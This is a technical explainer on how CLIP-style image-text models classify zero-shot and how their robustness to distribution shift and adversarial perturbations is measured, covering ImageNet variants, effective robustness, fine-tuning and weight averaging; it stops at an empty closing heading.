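# Zero-shot robustness of CLIP-style image-text models to distribution shift and adversarial perturbations

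## How CLIP classifies images and how robustness is measured

CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, is a family of computer vision models that OpenAI published in 2021. Most earlier image classifiers were supervised models, which learn from images that people have labelled using a fixed list of classes. The labels usually come from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that has long been the field's standard test. CLIP instead learned from 400 million images paired with text from the internet, and it can sort images into whatever classes a user names in words. This is called zero-shot classification because the model does not train on labelled images for the task.

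Robustness is how well a model keeps its accuracy when the images change. The change may be a distribution shift, such as a sketch instead of a photograph or a chair lying on its side, or an adversarial perturbation, in which someone alters the pixels to make the model err. CLIP drew attention partly because it lost far less accuracy than supervised models on several tests of distribution shift. Researchers dispute whether zero-shot models are more robust in general, and much of the disagreement is about what the tests contain and which models are compared.

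### Two encoders and a contrastive loss

A CLIP-style model consists of two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, which each convert their input into a list of numbers called an embedding. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes OpenAI's original models. Five of them use a ResNet (a convolutional network) as the image encoder, and three use a Vision Transformer, or ViT, which processes the image as a grid of patches. All eight use a Transformer as the text encoder. Labels such as ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 name the design of the image encoder. Supervised models with these designs also exist, so a CLIP ResNet-50 can be compared with an ordinary ResNet-50, although the two differ slightly because OpenAI modified the ResNet in several places.

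The team collected training data by searching for image-text pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries, including up to 20,000 pairs per query. They first trained the model to predict each image's caption, but this was slow because very different sentences can accompany the same photograph, which makes the exact words hard to predict. They then switched to the easier task of matching the images in a batch to their captions. Measured by zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, this made training about four times as efficient as predicting the caption's words while ignoring their order (a bag of words), which was itself about three times as fast as predicting the full caption.

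A training step starts from a batch of N image-caption pairs, where OpenAI used N = 32,768. Each encoder embeds its half of the batch. A linear projection maps the results into one shared space, and a normalisation gives every embedding length one. The dot product of two such embeddings is their cosine similarity, a number between −1 and 1. Comparing every image with every caption fills an N × N table, in which N entries belong to true pairs and the other N² − N to false ones. Write $u_i$ for the embedding of image i, $v_j$ for the embedding of caption j, and s for a positive scale factor. The loss, which training tries to make small, is then

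$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s\,u_i\cdot v_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s\,u_i\cdot v_j}}+\log\frac{e^{s\,u_i\cdot v_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s\,u_j\cdot v_i}}\right]$$

In the first logarithm, image i is a multiple-choice question with the N captions as options, and the logarithm is close to zero when the true caption gets nearly all the probability. The second does the same with caption i as the question and the N images as options, which makes the loss symmetric. The loss is contrastive because it depends on how similar a true pair is relative to the false pairs in its batch, so a high similarity doesn't lower the loss if the false pairs score just as high.

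The scale s is the inverse of the temperature, τ. Training adjusts s along with the model's other parameters, starting from about 14.3 (τ = 0.07). OpenAI capped s at 100 because training became unstable without a limit.

### From class names to a prediction

Nothing in this loss refers to a list of classes. The user supplies the list afterwards by writing a short caption, or prompt, for each class. The text encoder embeds the prompts once, the image encoder embeds each new picture, and the model picks the class whose prompt has the highest cosine similarity with the picture. If one wants probabilities, one multiplies the similarities by s and applies the softmax function, which is the same fraction that appears in the loss:

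$$p(k\mid x)=\frac{e^{s\,u\cdot v_k}}{\sum_{j}e^{s\,u\cdot v_j}}$$

Here $u$ is the embedding of the image $x$, and $v_k$ is the embedding of the prompt for class $k$. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a user wants to tell dogs, cats and trucks apart, and $s$ is at its cap of 100.

| Prompt | Cosine similarity | Times 100 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A photo of a dog. | 0.26 | 26 | 87.9% |
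| A photo of a cat. | 0.24 | 24 | 11.9% |
| A photo of a truck. | 0.20 | 20 | 0.2% |

The probability for "dog" is e²⁶ / (e²⁶ + e²⁴ + e²⁰) = 1 / (1 + e⁻² + e⁻⁶), or 0.879. With the scale at its starting value of 14.3, the same similarities would give 46%, 35% and 19%. The scale changes how confident the model appears but not which class ranks first, and accuracy depends only on the top-ranked class. Here "dog" leads "cat" by only 0.02 in cosine similarity. If a change to the image lowered the dog similarity by 0.015 and raised the cat similarity by the same amount, the model would answer "cat" with 73% confidence.

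The wording of the prompts affects accuracy. A bare class name is often ambiguous. ImageNet has one class for construction cranes and another for the birds, and "boxer" in a set of pet photographs means a dog. Captions in the training data are also rarely single words. Radford and colleagues found that the template "A photo of a {label}." raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points over the bare names. They gained another 3.5 points by putting each class name into 80 different templates and averaging the resulting embeddings. Zero-shot accuracy therefore depends on the prompts as well as the model. With its prompts, the best CLIP model classified 76.2% of ImageNet's test images correctly, about the same as the original ResNet-50 after supervised training on 1.28 million labelled images.

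In their final step, CLIP and supervised classifiers both multiply an image's features by a list of weights for each class and choose the class with the largest result. A supervised model learns these weights from labelled photographs, whereas CLIP uses the embeddings of the prompts.

### ImageNet and its shifted versions

ImageNet's standard test uses 50,000 validation images, 50 for each of the 1,000 classes. Papers often call these the test set because research rarely uses the official test labels. The images closely resemble the training images. Many come from Flickr, and the original annotators were told to collect only photographs, not paintings or drawings. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) notes that the images also tend to be simple, clear close-ups.

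A classifier can score well on such a test by relying on spurious features, which tend to accompany a class without defining it. For example, cows in photographs usually stand on green pasture, so a classifier can get many cows right by recognising the pasture. Hendrycks and colleagues found that supervised networks associated snow with shovels and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. Ordinary test accuracy does not reveal this weakness, because the test images contain the same associations as the training images. Researchers have therefore built test sets that keep the same classes but use images that come from elsewhere or look different.

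*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes natural from synthetic distribution shifts, and most later work follows this distinction. A natural shift uses unmodified images from another source or in another style, such as sketches drawn by people. A synthetic shift comes from altering existing test images by computer, for example by adding noise or making a photograph look like a painting.

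| Test set | Shift | Contents | How its makers built it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | Natural | 10,000 photos, 1,000 classes | Repeated ImageNet's own procedure with new Flickr photos from a similar period |
| ImageNet-R | Natural | 30,000 images, 200 classes | Searched mainly on Flickr for art, cartoons, toys, embroidery and other renditions |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Natural | 50,000 images, 1,000 classes | Searched Google Images for "sketch of" each class, in black and white |
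| ImageNet-A | Natural | 7,500 photos, 200 classes | Kept only photos that ResNet-50 classifiers got wrong |
| ObjectNet | Natural | 113 classes in common with ImageNet | Had crowd workers photograph objects with controlled backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | Natural | 1,109 images, 30 broad classes | Grouped neighbouring video frames that look alike to people |
| YTBB-Robust (Youtube-BB) | Natural | 2,530 images, 24 broad classes | Same method, with YouTube videos |
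| ImageNet-C | Synthetic | ImageNet's validation images | Applied 15 types of corruption at five severities each |
| Stylized ImageNet | Synthetic | ImageNet's images | Overwrote each image's texture with the style of an artwork |

ImageNetV2 is the mildest of the natural shifts, and it was unintended. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to reproduce the original test set closely, to see whether years of competition had tuned models to its particular images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the models' ranking hardly changed, which is evidence against tuning as the cause. Recht and colleagues attribute the drop to slightly harder images. Crowd workers had picked out the candidate images that fitted each class, and the share of workers who picked an image is a rough measure of how obvious it is. *Visual Recognition with Deep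 Nearest Centroids* (2022) describes the three resulting versions of the test set. "Matched Frequency" imitates the shares that workers gave to the original ImageNet images, "Threshold0.7" draws from images with a share of at least 0.7, and "Top Images" takes the ten most often picked per class. When Recht and colleagues kept only the easiest images, accuracies almost exactly matched the original ones. Taori and colleagues use Matched Frequency as their standard, so a drop on ImageNetV2 partly reflects how the images were selected. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a later estimate that correcting for bias in this selection shrinks the drop to less than 3.6%.

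ImageNet-R changes far more, because Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, collected images that ImageNet's annotators were told to leave out, such as cartoons. They ran searches such as "lighthouse cartoon", had crowd workers select the true lighthouses, and had graduate students check the result. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019) built ImageNet-Sketch by taking 100 search results per class, deleting the wrong ones by hand, and adding flipped and rotated copies where fewer than 50 images remained. ImageNet-R includes line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, so good results on the two sets are not fully independent evidence.

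ImageNet-A is difficult because of how its creators filtered the images. They downloaded photographs from Flickr, the nature site iNaturalist and the search engine DuckDuckGo, and ran two ResNet-50 classifiers on ten crops of each. They discarded a photograph if either classifier recognised any crop or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. For dragonflies, they started with 81,413 images. The classifier filter left 8,925, a second filter against repeated kinds of error left 1,452, and the team chose 80 of those by hand. People still classify about 90% of the set correctly. Taori and colleagues found that, because of this filter, supervised models less accurate than a ResNet-50 score close to chance on ImageNet-A, while models above that level improve very quickly.

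*Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) explains that ObjectNet's photographers varied the scene so that the usual link between an object and its surroundings no longer helps a model identify the object. The video sets test whether a model gives the same answer from one moment to the next. Each item consists of an "anchor" frame and up to 20 neighbouring frames that human reviewers judged similar to it. One score counts only the anchor frame. A stricter score counts the item as an error if the model gets any frame in the group wrong.

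The two video sets also have broader classes than ImageNet. To test an ordinary ImageNet classifier on them, researchers pool its predictions over the matching narrower classes. For example, ImageNet has no general class for people, so they pool baseball player, bridegroom and scuba diver to stand in for "person" in Youtube-BB. With CLIP, they can use "person" in the prompt instead.

ImageNet-C is the more widely used of the synthetic sets. *RobustART* (2021) sorts its 15 corruptions into noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as heavy JPEG compression. Some papers count 19 corruptions, including *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025), which still tests on ImageNet-C, ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

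Taori and colleagues and the CLIP paper by Radford and colleagues both report results on seven natural shifts, but their lists differ. Taori and colleagues count each video dataset twice, once for each scoring method, and do not include ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch. The CLIP paper counts each video dataset once, averaging the two scores, and adds ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch to reach seven. Its average over "the seven natural shifts" therefore gives weight to CLIP's results on drawings and artworks, which the original list would have left out.

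The other convention applies to test sets that cover only some of ImageNet's classes. The fair comparison is with standard accuracy on those same classes, which are usually easier to tell apart than the full 1,000. On standard ImageNet images, an ordinary ResNet-50 gets about 76% across all 1,000 classes but 92% on the 200 that ImageNet-R uses. It gets 36% on ImageNet-R. Comparing that with the full ImageNet score would understate the drop by 16 points.

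### Adversarial perturbations and the budget

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image that someone chooses to make a model err, usually by computing which pixel changes most increase the model's error. Taori and colleagues classify such perturbations as synthetic shift, as does *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022). It is clearer to separate them from corruptions such as noise and blur, because a corruption test applies the same disturbance to every model, while an adversarial test looks for the worst disturbance within some limit.

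That limit is the perturbation budget, written ε. If x is the original image and δ the change, the attacker may use any δ for which

$$\max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon$$

where i runs over the colour values of all the pixels. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so researchers write the budget as a fraction of 255. At a budget of 4/255, a colour value of 120 may end up anywhere between 116 and 124, and the attacker may do this to every value in the picture at once. Taori and colleagues attacked their models at 0.5/255 and 2/255. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, used 8/255. There are also budgets that limit the overall size of the change (its Euclidean length) instead of the largest single change, and numbers on that scale do not compare with numbers on this one.

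Studies of adversarial robustness report both clean accuracy and robust accuracy. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered images. Robust accuracy is the share of images the model still classifies correctly after a specified attack with a specified perturbation budget. Robust accuracy means little without the attack and budget, because a weak attack may have missed perturbations that would cause errors. It is at best an upper limit on the model's accuracy against a stronger attacker with the same budget.

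### Effective and relative robustness

Comparing two models' scores on a shifted test set doesn't show how much accuracy each one lost under the shift. Taori and colleagues give an example in which one model gets 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, while another gets 90% and 76%. The second model scores one point higher on the shifted set, but its accuracy fell 14 points, compared with 5 for the first. Its one-point lead may come entirely from being a better classifier in general.

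Comparing the drops does not settle the matter either, since drops also depend on standard accuracy. Among the models of Recht and colleagues, accuracy on ImageNetV2 follows a straight line with slope 1.11, so that better models lose somewhat less. Taori and colleagues therefore ask how a model does relative to what its standard accuracy would lead one to expect. For a model m with standard accuracy acc₁(m) and shifted accuracy acc₂(m), effective robustness is

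$$\rho(m)=\mathrm{acc}_2(m)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(m))$$

For a given standard accuracy, the function β gives the accuracy expected of a baseline model under distribution shift. Taori and colleagues estimated it from 78 standard models trained on ImageNet's own training set without special measures for robustness. They applied the logit transformation, logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), to each model's standard and shifted accuracies and fitted a straight line to the results. Applying the inverse transformation to the line's prediction gives β.

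Accuracies are transformed before fitting because a straight line fitted to plain percentages can predict values outside the range from 0 to 100%. Recht and colleagues' line, which was fitted to plain percentages, would predict a negative accuracy on ImageNetV2 for a model with 15% on ImageNet. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) used the closely related probit transformation for the same reason in *Accuracy on the Line*, and report that either transformation makes the linear trends substantially more precise.

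Effective robustness has a blind spot of its own. A procedure could make a model worse on both tests and still raise ρ, provided the shifted accuracy falls less than expected. So Taori and colleagues add relative robustness, the plain difference in shifted accuracy between a model m′ and the model m it is compared with:

$$\tau(m')=\mathrm{acc}_2(m')-\mathrm{acc}_2(m)$$

(This τ has nothing to do with the temperature.) They hold that a useful robustness measure should make both quantities positive.

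An example with real accuracies shows how far the two can diverge. The figures come from Wang and colleagues' benchmark.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Logit, ImageNet | Logit, ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ResNet-50 | 76.13% | 62.70% | 1.160 | 0.519 |
| Supervised ViT-B/16 | 84.20% | 74.13% | 1.673 | 1.053 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 59.85% | 52.64% | 0.399 | 0.106 |

The line through the two supervised models has slope (1.053 − 0.519) / (1.673 − 1.160), or about 1.04. CLIP's ImageNet logit is 0.761 below the supervised ResNet-50's, so the line predicts an ImageNetV2 logit of 0.519 − 1.04 × 0.761, or about −0.271, which corresponds to 43.3% accuracy. CLIP actually scored 52.64%, so its effective robustness is about +9.4 points. Its relative robustness against the supervised ResNet-50 is 52.64 − 62.70, or about −10.1 points.

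Both numbers are correct. CLIP's ResNet-50 keeps its accuracy under distribution shift much better than a supervised model with equally modest ImageNet accuracy would, but someone who wants correct labels for ImageNetV2 images would still do better with the supervised ResNet-50. Relative robustness was meant to compare a model before and after some treatment, and CLIP is not a treated version of the supervised ResNet-50. This comparison uses only the formula, and a weaker supervised baseline would make CLIP look better.

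The two-model baseline here only illustrates the arithmetic; real baselines use many models. Both supervised models in the table have ImageNet accuracies above 76%, so predicting CLIP's accuracy means extending the line 16 points below their range. Recht and colleagues' line, which is based on dozens of models with ImageNet accuracies from 21% to 83%, predicts 46.2% for CLIP, giving it an effective robustness of +6.4. As a check, the old supervised network AlexNet has an ImageNet accuracy of only 56.5% in their table but gets 44.0% on ImageNetV2, more than the two-model line predicts for a model at 59.85%. Fitting a straight line to the two models' raw percentages, without the logit transformation, would give CLIP an effective robustness of +13.0. CLIP's effective robustness stays positive in every case, and the sampling error on 10,000 images is only about one point either way, but the size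 of the effect doubles or halves with the choice of baseline.

### What the baseline takes for granted

Effective robustness makes sense only if ordinary models lie on a line. For ImageNetV2, the evidence that they do is very good. Miller and colleagues fitted a line to 219 ImageNet models and obtained an R² of 0.996, so standard accuracy accounts for nearly all the variation in shifted accuracy. In similar experiments on smaller datasets, varying the architecture, the length of training and the number of training images changed the models' accuracy but kept them on the same line. These results are a good reason to regard a model well above the line as unusual.

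The fit is looser on other test sets. Taori and colleagues report values of 0.95 for ObjectNet and 0.83 for the anchor frames of YTBB-Robust, where the classes match ImageNet's poorly. On ImageNet-A they had to fit separate lines below and above the accuracy of the ResNet-50 used to filter the images. In some settings there is hardly any linear trend. Miller and colleagues trained models to detect tumours in tissue samples and tested them on samples from a hospital that was not in the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95% on the new one. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the relationship, so that models with higher standard accuracy do worse under the shift. These results do not undermine the ImageNetV2 figures,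 but researchers need to check the fit before applying the method to a new test set.

Some researchers prefer a measure that needs no baseline. Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models*, call a classifier robust if it reaches at least 75% on ImageNet and keeps at least 90% of its accuracy under shift. This definition is simple and closer to what a user would care about, but the ratio partly rewards plain accuracy, which is the problem Taori and colleagues set out to remove. In Recht and colleagues' results, AlexNet keeps 78% of its ImageNet accuracy on ImageNetV2 and PNASNet, a far stronger supervised network, keeps 87%, although neither had any treatment for robustness.

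Once accuracy is controlled for, natural and synthetic robustness are only loosely related. Taori and colleagues tested 204 models in 213 conditions. Among the models that were not part of the baseline, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness to image corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial perturbations. Hendrycks and colleagues objected that training on artificially distorted images does help with some natural shifts, and their best combination of distortions cut a ResNet-50's error rate on ImageNet-R from 63.9% to 53.2%. Taori and colleagues then added these models to their own tests and confirmed a gain of about 10 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-R, but found none on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. Distorting the training images seems to help when the shift replaces an object's natural texture, as a cartoon does,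 but not when the photographs are just harder to classify or show objects from unusual viewpoints.

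## The case that zero-shot models are more robust than supervised ones

By 2015 a deep network had beaten the human score on ImageNet, but such networks kept making simple mistakes on other images. Radford and colleagues begin from the common explanation that deep networks rely on spurious features of their training data. Most of the studies behind this explanation had tested only models trained on ImageNet, so they could not show whether the fault lay with deep learning in general or with training on ImageNet.

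The argument is that training on ImageNet's labels rewards a model for using patterns that hold only in ImageNet's photographs, so part of a supervised model's ImageNet accuracy is lost when the test images come from another source. A zero-shot model did not train on ImageNet, so its accuracy there must come from patterns that also held in its own training data. These patterns are more likely to hold in a third set of images, so zero-shot models should have much higher effective robustness.

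This argument covers only spurious patterns specific to ImageNet. If polar bears also stand on snow in web photographs, CLIP can use the snow just as a supervised model does. Radford and colleagues note in a footnote that a zero-shot model can still exploit spurious patterns that its training data share with the test images.

### Radford and colleagues' evidence

If the argument is right, zero-shot CLIP should lie above the baseline of ImageNet models, and most of the accuracy CLIP then gains from training on ImageNet should not carry over to shifted images. Radford and colleagues found both results.

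"Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision" reports results averaged over seven natural distribution shifts. A supervised ResNet-101 with about the same ImageNet accuracy as the best zero-shot CLIP model makes five times as many mistakes on the shifted sets as on ImageNet. All the zero-shot CLIP models had much higher effective robustness than the ImageNet models and shrank the gap between ImageNet accuracy and shifted accuracy by up to 75%.

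In the second test, the team froze CLIP's image encoder and fitted a logistic regression to its features using ImageNet's labelled training images, so the class weights came from photographs instead of prompts. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, a gain that had previously taken the field roughly three years, but average accuracy under distribution shift fell slightly.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | Sketch | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
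|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 76.2 | 70.1 | 88.9 | 60.2 | 70.0 | 77.2 |
| CLIP, logistic regression | 85.4 | 75.9 | 84.2 | 57.4 | 66.2 | 75.3 |
| Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2 | 88.3 | 80.2 | 74.7 | 47.6 | 68.5 | 84.9 |
| FixResNeXt-101 | 86.4 | 78.0 | 80.0 | 59.1 | 57.8 | 68.4 |

The last two rows show the strongest earlier models, which both used very large image collections in addition to ImageNet. Zero-shot CLIP beat the best previous result on all seven sets except ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-A. The regression lowered CLIP's accuracy by 1.9 points on ImageNet-A and 2.8 on ImageNet-Sketch, and the losses were larger on ObjectNet (3.8 points) and ImageNet-R (4.7 points). It made no significant difference on the two video sets. It raised accuracy only on ImageNetV2, which copies ImageNet's procedure.

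Even that improvement is no more than an ordinary supervised model would show. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, give the coefficients of a baseline for ImageNetV2:

$$\beta(a)=\mathrm{logit}^{-1}\left[0.9225\,\mathrm{logit}(a)-0.4896\right]$$

For zero-shot CLIP, with a = 76.2%, the formula gives an expected accuracy of 64.2% on ImageNetV2. The actual accuracy was 70.1%, so effective robustness is +5.9 points. For the regression classifier, the formula gives 75.8% and the actual accuracy was 75.9%. Its effective robustness is therefore only +0.1 points, although its accuracy on ImageNetV2 is almost six points higher than zero-shot CLIP's.

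Radford and colleagues also fitted the regression to 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 labelled images per class. Effective robustness declined as the number of images grew and was mostly, though not entirely, gone with the full training set. The 16-image classifier is the most informative case because it matches zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet and uses the same frozen encoder, but is less robust. The difference must lie in the class weights. This fits the argument about ImageNet-only patterns, but another possible explanation is that weights made from text cover more styles than weights made from 16 photographs. In CLIP's training data, the word "lighthouse" accompanied drawings and souvenirs as well as photographs.

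Part of CLIP's advantage has to do with naming classes and not with recognising images. Writing prompts with each test set's own class names, instead of pooling ImageNet's classes, raised average effective robustness by 5 points, and most of that came from a few sets. On the anchor frames of Youtube-BB, zero-shot CLIP with the right names scored 95.2% and the regression classifier 68.7%. Since the regression hardly changed accuracy when both classifiers pooled ImageNet's classes, nearly all of that difference comes from the names. (The ObjectNet score in the table uses ImageNet's names; ObjectNet's own names add 2.3 points.)

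Radford and colleagues did not claim to have found the cause of CLIP's robustness. CLIP differs from the ImageNet models in its large and varied training data and in its use of captions, and either could make a model robust with or without fine-tuning. As a counterexample, they reported that zero-shot CLIP gets 88% accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, which is lower than logistic regression on the raw pixels. They searched the training data and found almost no images like MNIST's. They concluded that CLIP does little to fix the brittleness of deep learning and instead relies on training data so broad that most test images resemble something in it. If they are right, a zero-shot model is robust only on images similar to those in its training data.

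### Robustness during fine-tuning

Radford and colleagues asked other groups with large pre-trained models to check whether those models, too, were more robust before training on ImageNet. Andreassen and colleagues at Google did so with Big Transfer (BiT) models, which are ResNets trained on class labels, not captions. The largest BiT models were trained on JFT, Google's internal collection of 300 million images. The team matched JFT's classes to similar ImageNet classes so they could test such a model on ImageNet without training it on ImageNet. Its ImageNet accuracy was about 5 points below CLIP's, but it had the same effective robustness as CLIP on ImageNetV2.

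So a model can show this kind of robustness without captions or a contrastive loss. This supports equally the view that the robustness comes from not training on ImageNet and the view that it comes from large, varied training data. Separating the two requires experiments that vary only the training data.

Andreassen and colleagues then fine-tuned their models, continuing to train them on the new task, and tested them after every pass through the data. Models that started from random weights never rose noticeably above the baseline. Pre-trained models rose above it, peaked part-way through training and then fell back. By the end, they had lost their effective robustness on ImageNetV2 but kept some on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Larger models and more pre-training data gave higher peaks. Learning rate, loss function and optimiser made little difference.

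Two details complicate the simple argument. The models at the peak had already trained on ImageNet for a while, so a model can have high effective robustness after some exposure to a distribution. The BiT models also lost effective robustness even though their accuracy on shifted images kept rising throughout, because it rose more slowly than the baseline would predict. CLIP's accuracy, by contrast, fell on most shifted sets.

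In a small experiment, Andreassen and colleagues tested whether models lose effective robustness during fine-tuning because they forget what they learned earlier. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet to classify CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, and its ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39%. Mixing ImageNet images into the new training kept that accuracy at 63% but did not preserve any more effective robustness.

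The robust models also make different mistakes from standard models. About 4.8% of ImageNet's test images were misclassified by every standard model in the comparison. The best BiT model at its peak got 10% of these right, and zero-shot CLIP got about 8%. Normally a more accurate model correctly classifies nearly all the images that a weaker one does, plus some harder ones, but different images seem to be hard for the robust models.

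How much robustness fine-tuning removes depends on the test. In *Interpreting CLIP*, Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned CLIP-style models on ImageNet, covering five designs and several pretraining datasets. Averaged over five natural shifts, effective robustness fell in every design but stayed well above that of supervised models for almost all the pretraining datasets. Radford and colleagues' description of the benefit as "almost entirely gone" after full supervision is therefore too strong as a general rule.

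### Why fine-tuning can do damage

The logistic regression doesn't change CLIP's features, but fine-tuning usually changes the whole image encoder, which can reduce robustness further. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared full fine-tuning with linear probing, which fits a new final layer on frozen features. They tested both on ten distribution shifts, starting from CLIP and from another pre-trained model, MoCo-v2. Full fine-tuning had higher average accuracy than linear probing on familiar data (85% versus 83%) but lower average accuracy on shifted data (59% versus 66%).

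Their explanation uses a model with two linear layers, f(x) = v·Bx, where B extracts features and v, the head, turns them into an answer. Suppose the training inputs use only some directions of the input space, and the shifted inputs also use others. The gradient of the training loss with respect to B is then zero in the directions the training inputs don't use. Fine-tuning therefore changes the features along the training directions and leaves the rest unchanged, but the same head has to work for both.

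A small example with invented numbers shows the effect. Inputs have two coordinates, the correct answer is 2x₁ + 2x₂, and every training input has x₂ = 0. Pre-training has produced the single feature x₁ + x₂, which only needs to be doubled. Linear probing trains only v, the weight on this feature, and finds v = 2, which is right everywhere. Fine-tuning from v = 0 also changes b₁, the feature's weight on x₁, which starts at 1. Gradient descent with very small steps increases v and b₁ together, keeping v² − b₁² constant at −1, and stops when v·b₁ = 2, at v ≈ 1.25 and b₁ ≈ 1.60. The feature's weight on x₂ stays at 1 because x₂ is always 0 in training, so the model now computes 2x₁ + 1.25x₂. It makes no errors on the training data, but when x₁ = 0 and x₂ is positive, its answers are more than a third too low.

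If v had started at 2, the gradient would have been zero and nothing would have changed. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend fitting the head before fine-tuning. In their tests on ten shifts, this beat plain fine-tuning by 1 point on familiar data and 10 points on shifted data, and it changed the features 10 to 100 times less.

The theory assumes good pre-trained features and a large shift. Kumar and colleagues found that fine-tuning did better than linear probing with an older version of MoCo, and also when the shifted set closely resembled the training set. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports the opposite of the predicted ranking. Across six training domains, including infographics and quick drawings, linear probing had the lowest accuracy on other domains, 61%, and full fine-tuning the highest, 73%. A plausible reason is that frozen features work poorly when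 the new task is far from the pre-training data, which is not the case for CLIP and ImageNet.

Feature distortion also can't fully explain CLIP's loss of robustness. The logistic regression changed no features but still removed most of the effective robustness. Fine-tuning can also reduce CLIP's accuracy on shifted images even when it starts from the prompt-based class weights, which already work well.

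### Averaging the weights

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, did exactly that, and then found a simple way to undo the loss. Let θ₀ be the zero-shot model's weights, including the class weights made from prompts, and θ₁ the weights after fine-tuning on ImageNet. For a mixing coefficient α between 0 and 1, their method, WiSE-FT, uses the single model with weights

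$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1$$

The average takes no extra compute to run, and α = 0.5 was close to the best choice in most of their experiments. The results below are for OpenAI's largest CLIP model. The last column applies the ImageNetV2 baseline from above.

| Model | ImageNet | Average of five shifts | Effective robustness, ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6 | 73.4 | +5.8 |
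| New final layer only | 85.2 | 72.6 | +0.3 |
| New final layer, averaged | 83.7 | 75.9 | +2.8 |
| All layers fine-tuned | 86.2 | 68.6 | −0.1 |
| All layers, averaged | 86.8 | 76.9 | +1.8 |

The averaged model in the last row is more accurate than the zero-shot model on all five shifted sets, and more accurate than the fine-tuned model on ImageNet. Averaging also helped on six other shifts, including satellite images and wildlife photographs from new places, where zero-shot CLIP's accuracy is below 30%.

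When fine-tuning changes only the final layer, it is fairly clear why weight averaging works. Averaging the weights is then the same as averaging the two classifiers' scores for each class, so when the classifiers disagree, the one whose top class leads by a wider margin tends to determine the result. Wortsman and colleagues found that the fine-tuned classifier has the wider margin on ImageNet and the zero-shot classifier has it on shifted images, so the average mostly follows the zero-shot classifier on a sketch.

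It is less clear why averaging works when all layers are fine-tuned. Averaging two networks trained from different random weights normally gives a network that performs at chance. Fine-tuning apparently keeps the weights in a region where every model on the straight line between the original and fine-tuned weights performs well, but nobody has fully explained the region's shape.

The method also removes a practical danger that ImageNet accuracy alone would not reveal. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned models with two learning rates, and the resulting accuracies differed by only 0.3 points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 points under distribution shift.

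The results of averaging the zero-shot and fine-tuned weights refute a strong version of the original argument, that a model must avoid training on a distribution to do well on others. The averaged model draws on more than a million labelled ImageNet photographs, yet it handles shifted images better than the zero-shot model, which saw none of those labels. Fine-tuning reduces robustness when it overwrites the pre-trained weights. Being zero-shot is therefore a sign that pre-training is intact, not the source of the robustness. Wortsman and colleagues got a similar benefit with a Vision Transformer trained on JFT's class labels, so the effect isn't specific to CLIP.

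A weaker version of Radford and colleagues' argument still holds, because some of what CLIP gains from ImageNet fails to transfer. Averaging recovers all of the lost accuracy but only about a third of the effective robustness on ImageNetV2, since the baseline predicts higher accuracy for a model with 86.8% on ImageNet than for one with 76.6%.

Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, compared image embeddings before and after fine-tuning, using a similarity measure that equals 1 when two sets of embeddings differ only by rotation and scale. Similarity to the zero-shot model fell to 0.40 after fine-tuning and rose to 0.83 with weight averaging. They also used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each embedding as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Only 19% of the zero-shot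 model's features survived fine-tuning, and 43% survived in the averaged model. If weight averaging can restore accuracy under shift while more than half of the original features change, preserving the overall arrangement of the embeddings probably matters more than preserving each feature. Consistent with this, Morelli and colleagues report that penalising any movement of the embeddings is enough to recover most of the robustness. Their own method adds a penalty on features that were inactive in the original model, and matches or exceeds the best earlier results.

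### Fine-tuning and test-time adaptation in 2025 and 2026

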